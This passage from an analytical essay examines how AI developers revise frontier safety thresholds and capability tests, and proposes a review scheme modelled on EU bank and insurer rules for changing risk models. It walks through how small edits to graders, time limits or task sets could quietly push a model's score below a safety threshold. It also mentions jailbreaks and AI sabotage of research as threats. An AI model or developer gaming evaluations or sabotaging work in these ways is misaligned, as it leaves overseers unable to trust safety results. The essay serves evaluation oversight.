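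Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which required a prospectus telling investors about the company's risks. In the original filing, on October 26, it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. In an amendment on November 2, it added that it had failed to do so in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The amendment also contained the third-quarter accounts, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) mentioned the new safety text alongside them.

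In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published on November 9, Anthropic did not consider that the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a summary included in the card, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but was also uncertain. The next day, Anthropic amended the prospectus again. In the new text, which Zinner quotes, the company had determined that it had met the threshold, based on its forecasts for future models and its general pace of progress, not on observations of current models. Anthropic also removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

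The two documents are consistent because there are two ways to cross the threshold. One requires models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, and Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to that. The other depends on the pace of progress at the company and in its field, which need not involve any particular model.

Even so, the system card was misleading on its own, because a day later Anthropic announced the opposite conclusion about the threshold as a whole. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) titled his discussion of this part of the card "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2".

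Announcing that a threshold has been crossed on the basis of forecasts is cautious in one respect, because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them and a company that waits for a clear trend will make its safety decisions late. But outsiders can check a forecast only if they can see it. According to Zinner, Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

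The determination also exposed a gap in the policy. Some of Anthropic's duties, including a minimum requirement for outside review, apply to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as models that cross this threshold. But the company can cross the threshold through its expected rate of progress, even if no existing model has crossed it. In that case, the planned safety work for the threshold would begin, but the duties tied to highly capable models would not apply to any model. Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications".

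The company's financial interest here is hard to determine. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, describes a sale of 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion in total. Leaving a known risk out of a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, which is a reason to disclose it. News that AI is speeding up the company's research might also attract investors. Because of version 3.0 of its policy, crossing a threshold no longer obliged Anthropic to stop anything. Anthropic's policy page (2026), last updated on December 2, still lists version 3.4 as current.

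### Three smaller changes at Anthropic

In 2024, Anthropic replaced the autonomy tests named in its first policy without updating the policy. It disclosed the change that October in a review of its own compliance. Anthropic said the original tasks had been placeholders and the new ones better measured the intended standard, tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. The old policy was ambiguous about whether such a change needed a formal update.

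The same review also reported that one round of evaluations had finished three days late and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best one. In one area, Anthropic had not designed the tests with the promised safety margin, which was meant to catch danger before effective compute grew another sixfold. Anthropic found that all these lapses had posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and a better process for tracking compliance.

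Version 2.0 relaxed two requirements soon after Anthropic had missed them, extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six and dropping the sixfold margin. Anthropic argued that the short interval had led to rushed tests and that nobody could predict such margins with confidence. Both explanations are plausible, but the timing strengthens the criticism that Anthropic changed its requirements to suit its results. That criticism is weakest for the autonomy tests, because the company had called the original tests placeholders and reported the switch.

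On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed a safeguard, the ASL-3 security standard, which specifies which thieves the company must be able to keep away from a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 dropped the requirement for all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it needed the standard.

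This change loosened a requirement. Anthropic reasoned that the relevant biological threat involves large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that gets past the safeguards) than through theft. Few employees would be capable of stealing the model. For automated research, the main worry was sabotage by the AI.

The weak point is that one theft can give many people access if the thief publishes the weights. Jailbreaks may still be the more likely route, but developers can fix a jailbreak and cannot recall published weights. The threshold's old wording was clear, but Anthropic decided shortly before the standard came into use that it required too much.

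The edit of May 26, 2026, version 3.3, is harder to classify. Anthropic's first threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, written in March 2025, was the ability to substantially improve what a moderately resourced state program could develop. Under version 3.3, a model meets the threshold only if it can stand in for a world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise need. There are perhaps hundreds of such specialists. The team must also be able to carry out the whole process with the model's help, from designing the agent to spreading it.

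Anthropic said it made the change to track the threat more closely. Because a model must cover the whole process, the threshold is harder to cross than one that requires only substantial help with part of the work. Other details make it stricter, or at least less likely to drift. For example, Anthropic compares the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. If each new model were compared with the one before it instead, each might add only a little, and none would ever cross the threshold.

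In September, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could help a person with basic training make a known weapon but could not replace rare experts. It is unclear how the model would have fared under the March 2025 wording, because "substantially improve" leaves a lot of room for judgment. That vagueness supports Anthropic's view that the threshold needed work.

Version 3.3 also revised the rules on when Anthropic must publish a new risk analysis between its regular reports. The earlier essay *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* argues that the company had missed such a deadline, because it gave launch partners access to Mythos weeks before it published anything. The current rule applies when Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it "determines" is significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed, so the company decides whether the rule applies.

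### OpenAI: fewer categories, then a hard case

OpenAI made its main revision to the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The original framework covered four areas, including persuasion, and rated each as Low, Medium, High or Critical. The revision removed the persuasion category and kept only the High and Critical levels.

Removing the lower levels made little difference to what OpenAI could release, because its rules already allowed it to release models rated Medium. But outsiders lost a way to see that models were getting closer to High. A move from Low to Medium used to give them some warning, and the new system doesn't distinguish between models below High. The change also removed the level for which OpenAI had assembled SWE-bench Verified, the programming test with the faulty checks.

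OpenAI clearly loosened its framework when it removed persuasion in April 2025. Previously, a model whose persuasive abilities were still High after safeguards could not be released. Now no result on a persuasion test can hold up a release under the framework. In 2024, OpenAI had rated GPT-4o Medium for persuasion and Low, the bottom level, for everything else.

OpenAI reserved the framework for severe harms that it could measure and that would be sudden or irreversible. It planned to handle persuasion through usage rules, such as limits on political campaigning, and by investigating misuse. This division is reasonable because influence campaigns usually do their damage gradually. But usage rules apply after a model is released, so they cannot stop a release as a threshold can.

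Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI. In September 2025 it tightened its Frontier Safety Framework by adding a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. The addition suggests that a threshold can be set for this kind of risk, though it does not prove that OpenAI was wrong.

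The Astra case put more pressure on OpenAI's framework in 2026. On August 7, the company warned that the model might qualify as Critical. Before deciding, it announced that it would rewrite the framework, but on September 1 it designated Astra as Critical under the existing text.

The order of events matters because a company that expects an unwelcome result and plans to rewrite its rules could rewrite them first. OpenAI applied the old threshold and accepted the resulting delay, though it could have argued, perhaps correctly, that a text from April 2025 did not suit a model like Astra. This is the clearest case at either company of a developer accepting an unfavorable result under the old wording.

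The consequence of crossing the threshold was more flexible than the threshold itself, because a halt in development lasts only until OpenAI has specified the necessary safeguards, so the company largely controls its length. OpenAI was still using the 2025 categories and levels when it rated GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it will carry out its promised rewrite with a model already over its highest threshold. Raising the Critical threshold for cyberattacks could put Astra or its successors back below it.

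### The dispute over moving goalposts

Critics can point to the timing of Anthropic's edits. The company excluded more insiders from its security standard eight days before it needed that standard, dropped the entry-level threshold two weeks after writing that crossing it was hard to rule out, and settled the meaning of "double" days before the Mythos Preview card. The July edit took effect on July 8. METR later considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed even the revised threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

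Some of these changes are less suspicious than they look. Anthropic published system cards for at least six new models between February and November 2026. The two-week periods before those releases add up to 84 days out of roughly 280, so an edit made on a random day had about a 30% chance of falling in one of them. Staff are also most likely to find a flaw in a threshold when they have to apply it to a real model. The change to the entry-level threshold is harder to excuse on these grounds, because the difficulty of ruling out that models had reached it was evidence that they were close, and a cautious company could have treated it as crossed.

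None of Anthropic's revisions to its automated-research threshold clearly made the threshold easier to cross. If the early wording had only been vague, one might expect some revisions to make it easier to cross and others to make it harder.

But the same one-way pattern could result from caution rather than self-interest. Developers may have deliberately set early thresholds low, while they knew little about the threats, and raised them as they learned more. Anthropic gave roughly this explanation for its old threshold for self-copying models, which it had used while developing "a better sense of potential threats".

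Anthropic could have judged the same model under the old and new wording and published both results. Readers would then know whether the edit was harmless for the time being or, if the results differed, exactly what the company had gained from it. Anthropic's changelog gives reasons for its edits but doesn't report any result under both versions. Nobody outside the company can tell, for instance, whether Mythos 5, released in June 2026, would have crossed the entry-level threshold that Anthropic dropped in February.

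## Deciding which changes need review

Anthropic's changelog lists edits to its policy, but a developer can also change a test's result by shortening a time limit or upgrading the software that runs the test. Teams make such edits all the time, and independent reviewers could not check every one, so a developer needs rules for identifying *material changes*, which are those large or important enough to need independent review before use. EU banks and insurers have worked under legal rules of this kind for about a decade.

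### An inventory of the method

Before developers can sort changes, they have to list every component that can alter a result, from the threat model to the consequence. The entry for elicitation, for example, should include the prompts, the tools, the time limit, the number of attempts and the version of the test software. The list should include even the names of settings, because the name of one setting revealed part of the answer in OpenAI's protein test.

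A second team can check the list by using it to repeat the test on the same model. If the two results differ by more than chance would explain, the list is missing something.

Each component needs a version number and a named owner who records every edit with its date and reason. The whole method needs a version number too, and every published result should include it. Version numbers would have exposed the mismatched formulas at S&P and made it easy to list the Moody's ratings that came from the faulty code.

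Insurers in the EU must keep a record like this for the risk models that set their capital. EIOPA's *Changes to the internal model*, a page in the EU insurance authority's online rulebook, sets out what the record must contain. Insurers must give a reason for every change, however small. If a change has a material effect on the results, they must also compare the results before and after it, using the same valuation date.

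The inventory should also include a *frozen reference version*, an unchanged copy of an earlier method. The developer has to store the old software and prompts as well as the tasks. If the grader is an AI model hosted by another company, that company may retire it, so the developer should use a model it can keep. The developer does not have to base decisions on the frozen version. Even if its answers leak or its tasks turn out to be faulty, the developer can still use it to measure how much the method has changed since.

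### Percentages and lists in EU banking law

Many large EU banks use their own risk models to calculate their *risk-weighted assets*, the sum of their loans and other assets, each multiplied by a percentage that reflects its risk. A €100 million loan with a weight of 50% adds €50 million to the total. A bank must hold capital in proportion to this total, so a change of method that lowers the total saves the bank money.

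*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) sorts changes to banks' credit-risk models into three classes. Banks need their supervisor's approval for material changes. They must notify the supervisor of some others at least two months before making them, and can report the rest afterwards, at least once a year.

Two tests determine a change's class, and a change that meets either one is material and needs approval. The first test is numerical, and a change meets it by lowering the whole group's risk-weighted assets for credit risk by 1.5%, or those covered by a single rating system by 15%. A 5% fall in one system's risk-weighted assets requires advance notice. The bank must calculate the effect on the same loans at the same point in time, so that changes in its lending do not distort the comparison.

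For an invented bank with €200 billion of these assets, the numerical test works like this:

| Rating system | Before | After | Change in the system | Change in the group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | €40bn | €39bn | −2.5% | −0.5% | Report afterwards |
| Mortgages | €40bn | €37.6bn | −6% | −1.2% | Two months' notice |
| Mortgages | €40bn | €36.8bn | −8% | −1.6% | Approval |
| Small-business loans | €2bn | €1.68bn | −16% | −0.16% | Approval |
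| Mortgages | €40bn | €46bn | +15% | +3% | Report afterwards |

The other test is a list of changes that need approval whatever their numerical effect. The 2014 regulation has a long list, which includes any change to the definition of default and any change of the basic method for estimating losses.

This list proved too long. On March 30, 2026, the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts detailed rules for EU banks, proposed a shorter one. Its *Final Report on RTS on Assessing Materiality of IRB Model Changes* (2026) acknowledged that the volume of applications had strained supervisors, delayed improvements and left less time to investigate problems that supervisors had noticed themselves. Banks complained that some approvals had taken several years. The draft, which needs the European Commission's endorsement, keeps the percentages, but mainly fundamental redesigns would always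 need approval. Most other changes would need it only if they crossed a numerical threshold.

The EBA considered dropping the list altogether, which would have cut the number of material changes by about 70%. It thought this cut was unwarranted, mainly because a fundamental change to how a risk model ranks borrowers may have little effect now but a large one at a different stage of the business cycle. It also rejected a proposal to require approval only for changes that met both tests, because a large fall in measured risk should generally get a supervisor's attention even if the change that caused it is not on the list.

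### Major and minor changes at insurers

EU insurance law, known as Solvency II, leaves more of this classification to each company. An insurer that wants to use its own risk model must write a policy for changing it, and the supervisor approves the model and the policy together. According to EIOPA's *Policy for changing the full and partial internal models*, the policy must specify which changes are major and which are minor. The supervisor must approve major changes in advance, but the insurer can make minor ones without approval if they follow the policy. Changes to the policy itself always need approval, because otherwise an insurer could redefine a major change as minor to avoid review.

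The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/460* (2015) states that minor changes need approval if together they count as major, but does not explain how to add them up. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises insurers under a version of the same rules, gives a starting point, which is to add up the sizes of the effects and ignore their direction unless the insurer can show why two changes should offset each other. If one change lowers required capital by 2% and another raises it by 2%, the total is 4%. The count restarts once a year, or when the supervisor approves a major change.

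The PRA also encourages insurers to treat some changes as major regardless of their effect on capital, such as a fundamental change to a method or a key expert judgment. The need for a senior person's signature may also indicate that a change is major. Insurers can justify their numerical limits by showing which past changes would have exceeded them.

A risk model can contain thousands of simple parameters, and some respondents to a consultation warned that treating every update as a change would overburden everyone. EIOPA's *Final Report Internal Models* (2014) still kept parameter updates within the scope of the policy, because they help determine whether a risk model remains appropriate.

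### A sorting scheme for AI tests

An AI developer could combine the banks' two tests with the insurers' rule on small changes:

| Treatment | Changes |
|---|---|
| Always review | Moving a threshold; changing a scoring rule; removing tasks or a whole test; dropping a route to harm from the threat model; weakening a consequence; changing this scheme |
| Review above a numerical effect | Changing prompts, tools, time limits or test software; changing the grader; adding or repairing tasks |
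| Log only | Correcting a typo in a report; changing how a chart looks; any change from the row above whose effect, alone and combined with earlier ones, stays under the line |

Scoring rules belong in the top row because a new rule, like a redesigned bank risk model, may have no effect until conditions change. Suppose a developer starts counting refusals as failures instead of successes. If its current model never refuses, the score stays the same. But GPT-6 Astra declined so many of OpenAI's questions on tacit biological knowledge that the same change would have moved its score from above the threshold to below it.

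Removing tasks belongs there too, although the EBA's draft would require only advance notice for a similar change, removing a test that checks whether a bank's risk model works. The EBA reasoned that this does not directly alter the bank's risk estimates. But removing tasks from an AI safety test directly alters the result that determines which safeguards a model needs, so it is closer to changing the risk model itself.

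For the middle row, the developer has to choose a numerical review line. If the line is 2 percentage points, the shorter time limit that lowered the invented model's score by eight of 200 tasks (4 points) would need review, and so would the stricter grader that lowered it by six (3 points). An edit should also go to review, however small its effect, if it moves any model across a threshold. A developer can test the line as insurers do, by checking which of its past changes would have needed review under it.

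The banks' numerical test counts only decreases in measured risk. Copying that would be a mistake, because an edit to an AI test can lower one model's score and raise another's. A tightening can also offset a loosening, as when a developer raises a score with better prompts and lowers it again with a stricter grader. It's safer to count effects in both directions, though changes that tighten a test can go through a lighter procedure. The EBA draft makes this distinction for banks' own checks, requiring a bank to announce an unequivocally more lenient check in advance but letting it report a stricter one afterwards.

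A change may deserve review even if it leaves the score the same. Suppose a new grader rejects six of the 104 solutions that the old one accepted, and accepts six that the old one rejected. The score is still 52%, but the two graders disagree on 12 solutions. The EBA's draft includes a measure that would catch this, which it uses for changes to the definition of default. The bank counts every loan whose classification changes, in either direction, and divides the total by the number of defaults before the change. The equivalent here is 12 divided by 104, or 11.5%.

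### New readings of old words

S&P adopted a new formula for mortgage bonds without putting it through the firm's change procedure, because it treated the formula as an "interpretation", which was exempt. A scheme for deciding which changes to AI tests need review would miss similar changes if it covered only edits to written text.

The remedy is to classify a new interpretation by what it affects. If it can change whether a model crosses a threshold, it belongs in the top row with changes to thresholds, even if the wording stays the same. When Anthropic decided what it means to compress two years of AI progress into one, it rewrote the sentence, so the choice appeared in its changelog. If it had adopted the same interpretation in an internal memo, the effect on the threshold would have been the same, but outsiders would not have seen the change.

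Staff cannot send every judgment to review. A grader who decides whether one unusual answer is correct is applying the method, but a decision to accept all answers of that kind is a rule that changes the method. Banking law makes a similar distinction. Under the EBA draft, a bank that runs new loans through an approved risk model has not changed the model, but a bank that recalibrates it has, even if it does so only because of new data.

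The decision is harder when a developer first applies a vague phrase, because there is no earlier reading to compare with. The developer can still list the plausible readings, work out the result under each, and send the choice to review if the results differ. If doubt remains, the developer can follow the rule in the banks' 2014 regulation and put the change in the highest class it might belong to.

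### Five small edits

Suppose the invented developer makes five edits to its test, with a review line of 2 points and a threshold of 50%. Each edit makes the model fail three more of the 200 tasks, which lowers its score by 1.5 points.

| Edit | Tasks solved | Score | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the frozen version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 104 | 52% | – | – |
| Shorter time limit | 101 | 50.5% | −1.5 | −1.5 |
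| Stricter grader | 98 | 49% | −1.5 | −3 |
| One fewer software tool | 95 | 47.5% | −1.5 | −4.5 |
| Shorter instructions | 92 | 46% | −1.5 | −6 |
| Lower limit on written reasoning | 89 | 44.5% | −1.5 | −7.5 |

If the developer compares each version only with the one before it, no single edit changes the score by 2 points, so the score falls from 52% to 44.5% without a review, and the developer no longer has to apply stronger safeguards to a model that previously required them. If the developer compares each version with the frozen one, the total change reaches 3 points at the second edit, and the reviewer can consider the time limit and the grader together.

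The rule about crossing a threshold would also have caught the second edit, which took the score from 50.5% to 49%. But it would have caught nothing if the developer had made the same five edits a few months earlier, when its best model scored about 30%. The new model would then have scored 44.5%, and only a run on the frozen version would have shown that it could score 52%.

After a reviewer approves the first two edits, the developer can reasonably make the approved version the new frozen one, so that reviewers don't have to approve the same edits twice. Later changes are then measured from 49%. The third edit brings the score to 47.5%, which is within the line, and the fourth brings it to 46%, which triggers another review. But each reviewer would see a fall of only 3 points. The developer should therefore also keep the original version and report the full distance from it, which is 7.5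 points by the end.

The insurers' annual restart has a similar weakness. An insurer or developer that made one of these edits each year would never accumulate more than 1.5 points before the count went back to zero. But adding up the sizes of the edits catches changes that a comparison with the frozen version can miss. If three edits lower the score by 1.5 points each and two raise it by 1.5 each, the current version scores only 1.5 points below the frozen one, but the sizes add up to 7.5. The developer has changed the test a good deal, and the effects may not cancel out for the next model.

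Developers should periodically compare the full current method with the frozen one, because the effects of edits measured separately may not sum to their combined effect. A shorter time limit and a missing tool might each make the model fail three more tasks when tested alone, but if they are the same three tasks, the two edits together still add only three failures. The comparison is useful only if the developer can distinguish a real effect of a point or two from chance.

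### Slow fixes and split changes

The experience of EU banks partly supports the objection that sorting changes slows down urgent repairs. A developer that finds a broken grader should not have to keep using it for months while a committee considers the replacement. Long waits also discourage people from looking for faults.

Part of the answer is to keep the top row short, as the EBA is now trying to do. Most repairs to a grader or test software fall in the middle row, and many will have too small an effect to need review. A developer can also run the repaired test immediately and report its result beside the old one, since review only has to happen before anyone uses the new result to make a decision. In an emergency, the developer can allow a temporary change, with a prompt review afterwards.

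A general exemption for repairs would be too broad. Banks asked the EBA to exempt changes that their supervisor had ordered, but it refused, saying the rules apply whatever the reason for a change. This seems right for AI tests too, because even correct repairs can lower a score below a threshold, as when the invented developer removed nine faulty tasks.

Shortening the rules also carries a risk. EIOPA consulted on deleting around 83 of 294 guidelines for insurers, including some on risk models, partly because the practices they describe are now well established. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Consultation Summary Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines* (2026) objected that companies may behave consistently because the guidelines exist. A developer that drops a review rule because nobody has broken it lately would likewise risk losing the behavior the rule was producing.

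The other common objection is that any numerical threshold encourages people to split a large change into parts that each fall below it. The 2014 regulation forbids banks to do this, but a ban alone is hard to enforce because somebody has to show that the parts belonged together. Under the EBA's more specific draft, changes of the same kind to one rating system count as one change, and so do different changes that a bank makes at the same time. If a bank changes how it treats collateral for houses first and for offices later, it must measure the combined effect. It may split a change that takes more than a year to introduce, but only under a plan it has told its supervisor about.

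Comparing an AI test with a frozen version removes most of the benefit of splitting a large change into smaller ones, because the total change is the same however many steps the developer takes. Reviewers do not have to prove that anyone intended to stay below the threshold for review.

Combining changes can hide their effects just as splitting them can. A developer could package an edit that lowers the score by 4 points with one that raises it by 3, and report a net effect of 1 point. The draft banking rules address this by requiring a breakdown of the effect of each change in a package. They also require someone independent within the bank to check how the bank has classified the change. An AI developer needs this independent check too, because the staff who want an edit will usually be the first to decide whether it is material.

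## Measuring what a change does to the results

A 2-point review line works only if the developer can measure how much a change of method moves a score, separately from any change in the models. In a *side-by-side run*, the developer applies the old and new methods to the same models, so any difference in scores comes from the method or from chance.

### Choosing the models and holding the rest fixed

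A developer that has kept every answer can test a new grader, a new scoring rule or a shorter task list on the stored answers, without running the model again. A change to the prompts, tools, time limit or test software affects what the model does, so the developer has to run the model again under both the old and new methods.

One model is not enough, because the same change can help one model and hurt another. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published scientific papers from their code and data. The Princeton team that maintains its leaderboard ran models through its own agent setup, CORE-Agent, until a researcher, Nicholas Carlini, submitted results from Anthropic's Claude Code. The team checked them in December 2025 and published both sets of scores in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The percentages correspond to these counts out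 of 45 tasks:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 (42%) | 35 (78%) | +16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 (44%) | 28 (62%) | +8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15 (33%) | 21 (47%) | +6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 23 (51%) | 19 (42%) | −4 |

Each figure comes from a single run, so a difference of four tasks could be luck, but a difference of 16 is unlikely to be. Opus 4.1 had the best score with the old setup. If the team had tried the new setup only on that model, it would have concluded that the switch made little difference or did slight harm. The team was unsure of the cause but suggested that newer Claude models might be tuned to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions had begun to hinder more capable models. Whatever the cause, a danger test that kept the old setup would have badly understated Opus 4.5's abilities.

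A side-by-side run should therefore include the model awaiting a decision, the most capable earlier model and at least one well below the threshold. The developer has already made decisions about the earlier models, so it can also see whether the new method would have changed those decisions.

Everything except the change being measured should stay the same, including the model version, reasoning effort, number of attempts and safeguards. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions of those models than the ones it tested at launch. If an older model's score differs between two system cards, the cause could therefore be a change in the test or an update to the model.

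Limits on effort are especially awkward to hold fixed. Lee and Brumley's *ExploitBench* (2026), which introduced the test of attacks on Chrome's V8 engine, allowed each attempt 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking and one action. They argued that a time limit penalizes models on slow servers and a cost limit penalizes expensive ones. That is a good reason to count turns, but a turn limit can also hold one model back more than another. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), reports that Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5% on a newer version of the test, and attributes the low score to the 300-turn limit. With fewer limits, the same model scored 11.5%.

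### How much of a difference is chance

The invented model from earlier solved 104 of 200 tasks, or 52%. Those 200 tasks are a sample of all the similar tasks the developer could have written, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. For a task that a model either solves or fails, the variance is the share solved times the share failed, here 0.52 × 0.48 = 0.2496. Averaging over 200 tasks divides the variance by 200, and the square root of the result is the standard error, about 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. A 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, or about 7 points, so the model's score on all such tasks could plausibly be from 45% to 59%.

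With margins that wide, it may seem hopeless to look for an effect of a few points. But the developer doesn't have to compare two independent scores. Suppose it applies a new grader to the same 200 answers:

| | New grader accepts | New grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Old grader accepts | 86 | 18 |
| Old grader rejects | 4 | 92 |

The graders disagree on 22 answers, of which 18 change from correct to incorrect and 4 from incorrect to correct. The number of solved tasks therefore falls from 104 to 90, and the score falls from 52% to 45%.

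The margin comes from scoring each task −1 if the change turned a success into a failure, +1 if it turned a failure into a success, and 0 if the result stayed the same. The average score is −14/200, or −0.07. The average of the squares is 22/200, or 0.11, because each disagreement counts as 1 in either direction. The variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, 0.11 − 0.0049 = 0.1051. Dividing by 200 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.023, so the 95% margin is about 4.5 points. The new grader lowers the score by between 2.5 and 11.5 points.

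If the developer had instead given each grader its own set of 200 tasks and got the same two scores, each score would have had a margin of about 7 points. The margin on the difference would have been √(7² + 7²), or nearly 10 points, so a 7-point fall could easily have been due to chance. The paired comparison is more precise because the same tasks are hard or easy under both graders, and the 178 answers on which they agree don't add noise to the difference.

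The fall of 14 is exact for these answers, so the developer can tell without a margin of error that the model has dropped below a 50% threshold. The margin of error matters when the developer wants to know whether the grader will be stricter on other tasks of the same kind.

Changes that require new runs add another source of noise, because a model rarely solves exactly the same tasks twice. The developer can measure this noise by running the old method twice. If 20 task results change between those two runs, 10 in each direction, then 22 changes after a switch of method are not unusual. But an 18 to 4 split among those 22 is unusual, because a split at least that uneven would occur only about once in 230 tries if upward and downward changes were equally likely.

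Small tests can also make a harmful change look harmless. If a change to a 200-task test turns 12 successes into failures and 8 failures into successes, the score falls by 2 points, with a margin of error of 4.4 points. The developer could truthfully write that the effect was not statistically significant, although the data are compatible with a fall of more than 6 points. If results flipped at the same rate, the test would need almost 1,000 tasks to reduce the margin to 2 points. A review line should therefore apply to the measured effect, even if chance could explain it. Otherwise, the owner of a smaller, noisier test could make changes with larger effects without review.

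These formulas also assume that the tasks are independent. If 200 tasks consist of ten variations on each of 20 problems, a grader that mishandles one variation will probably mishandle the others, so the real margin is wider than the formulas give.

### Cleaning a test from one side

Careful statistics do not help if the new method comes from an uneven search for faults. Suppose staff carefully check the tasks that the invented model solved for leaked answers and other defects, but only glance at the ones it failed. They remove 16 faulty tasks, 14 of which the model had solved. A colleague then checks the failed tasks just as carefully and finds 12 more faulty ones.

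| Tasks removed | Solved | Remaining | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 104 | 200 | 52.0% |
| 16 faulty tasks, 14 of them solved | 90 | 184 | 48.9% |
| 12 more faulty tasks, all failed | 90 | 172 | 52.3% |

Stopping after the first 16 would have put the model under a 50% threshold, and a reviewer who looked only at the removed tasks would have found nothing wrong with any of them.

The reviewer needs to know which tasks the staff checked for faults. After the first search, the staff had found faults in 13% of the solved tasks and 2% of the failed ones. After the second, the figures were 13% and 15%. A gap like the first one should prompt someone to ask whether both groups got the same attention, though it does not prove bias, since leaked answers naturally turn up among solved tasks and broken checks among failed ones. The simplest safeguard is to have people check the tasks without knowing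 which ones the model solved.

In the second half of the CORE-Bench case, one-sided checking raised a score. Carlini had also found grading errors. The team had run each task three times and set the automatic grader to accept answers within a range based on those runs. When all three runs gave identical results, the range was a single value, so the grader rejected correct answers that differed by a tiny rounding error. Other questions had more than one reasonable interpretation. The team checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand, marked eight affected tasks as correct, and removed one task because its dataset was no longer online.

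These corrections raised the score from 78% to 95%. The exact percentages match 35 of 45 tasks solved before and 42 of 44 after, a net gain of seven, so one of the eight tasks had probably already counted as solved.

The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard shows both scores for Opus 4.5 but only the automatic grade for every other entry. Sonnet 4.5 failed 17 tasks with the same setup, and some of those answers may also have been right. A fair comparison therefore uses the automatic grade for both models, 78% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Sonnet 4.5, rather than Opus 4.5's other score of 95%. The checks the team describes also concentrated on unsolved tasks, and rechecking those can only raise a score.

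The team understandably missed the errors earlier, because the best score was around 20% when it built the test, and weak models seldom got far enough to give a correct answer in an unexpected form. A grader that works well on older models can fail on newer ones, which is another reason to include the newest model in every side-by-side run.

### METR's new tasks and new software

In January 2026, METR, the nonprofit evaluator, changed both the tasks and the test software for its best-known measure at once, and separated the effects of the two changes (METR, 2026). The measure is a model's *time horizon*, the length of software task it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a human expert would need. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228. It also moved from its own test software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a system built by the UK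 AI Security Institute.

METR produced new estimates for 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and published the old and new results in the same table. The estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, and the one for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell, one from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and the other from 5.4 to 3.5.

To isolate the software, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both systems, and three of them on the new tasks in both. For OpenAI's o3, this gives all four combinations:

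| o3's time horizon | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| New tasks | 116 minutes | 119 minutes |

Switching from the old software, Vivaria, to the new software, Inspect, lowered o3's horizon by 16 minutes on the old tasks but raised it by 3 minutes on the new ones. Switching to the new tasks raised the horizon by 22 minutes in Vivaria and 41 in Inspect. All four figures are very uncertain, so some of the variation is noise, but a developer that made only one of these comparisons could have reported quite a different effect. A paired test across the old tasks found that o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better in Vivaria than in Inspect. METR concluded that the software accounted for a relatively small share of the overall change and that most of it came from the tasks and from random variation.

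Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because those intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, and the two versions share many of theirs. METR made this point about the growth trend. Using an interval meant for independent samples makes a real shift look like noise, which is the same mistake as giving each grader its own 200 tasks.

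The revision also made AI seem to be improving faster. METR originally reported that time horizons doubled every 196 days, or about seven months. The new version gave 131 days for models since 2023. *METR Time Horizons*, a post by an outside reader, called the much faster estimates of progress the most relevant news in the update. But about half of the difference comes from counting only models since 2023, for which the old version had already given 165 days. The remaining 34 days come from the new method and a slightly different selection of models. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, which would mean the measure itself had changed a little.

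The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR had no new estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and reused the old ones. If their estimates had dropped as GPT-4's did, the long-run trend would have become steeper.

### ExploitBench and the newer flaws

OpenAI's tests of Astra show how a second change can get in the way of measuring the first. When OpenAI built its newer version of ExploitBench because of possible leaks, it kept the original test and published results on both for Astra and for GPT-5.6 Sol:

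| | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, 41 older flaws | 100% | 78.5% |
| Internal version, 20 flaws from June to August 2026 | 39.0% | 5.5% |

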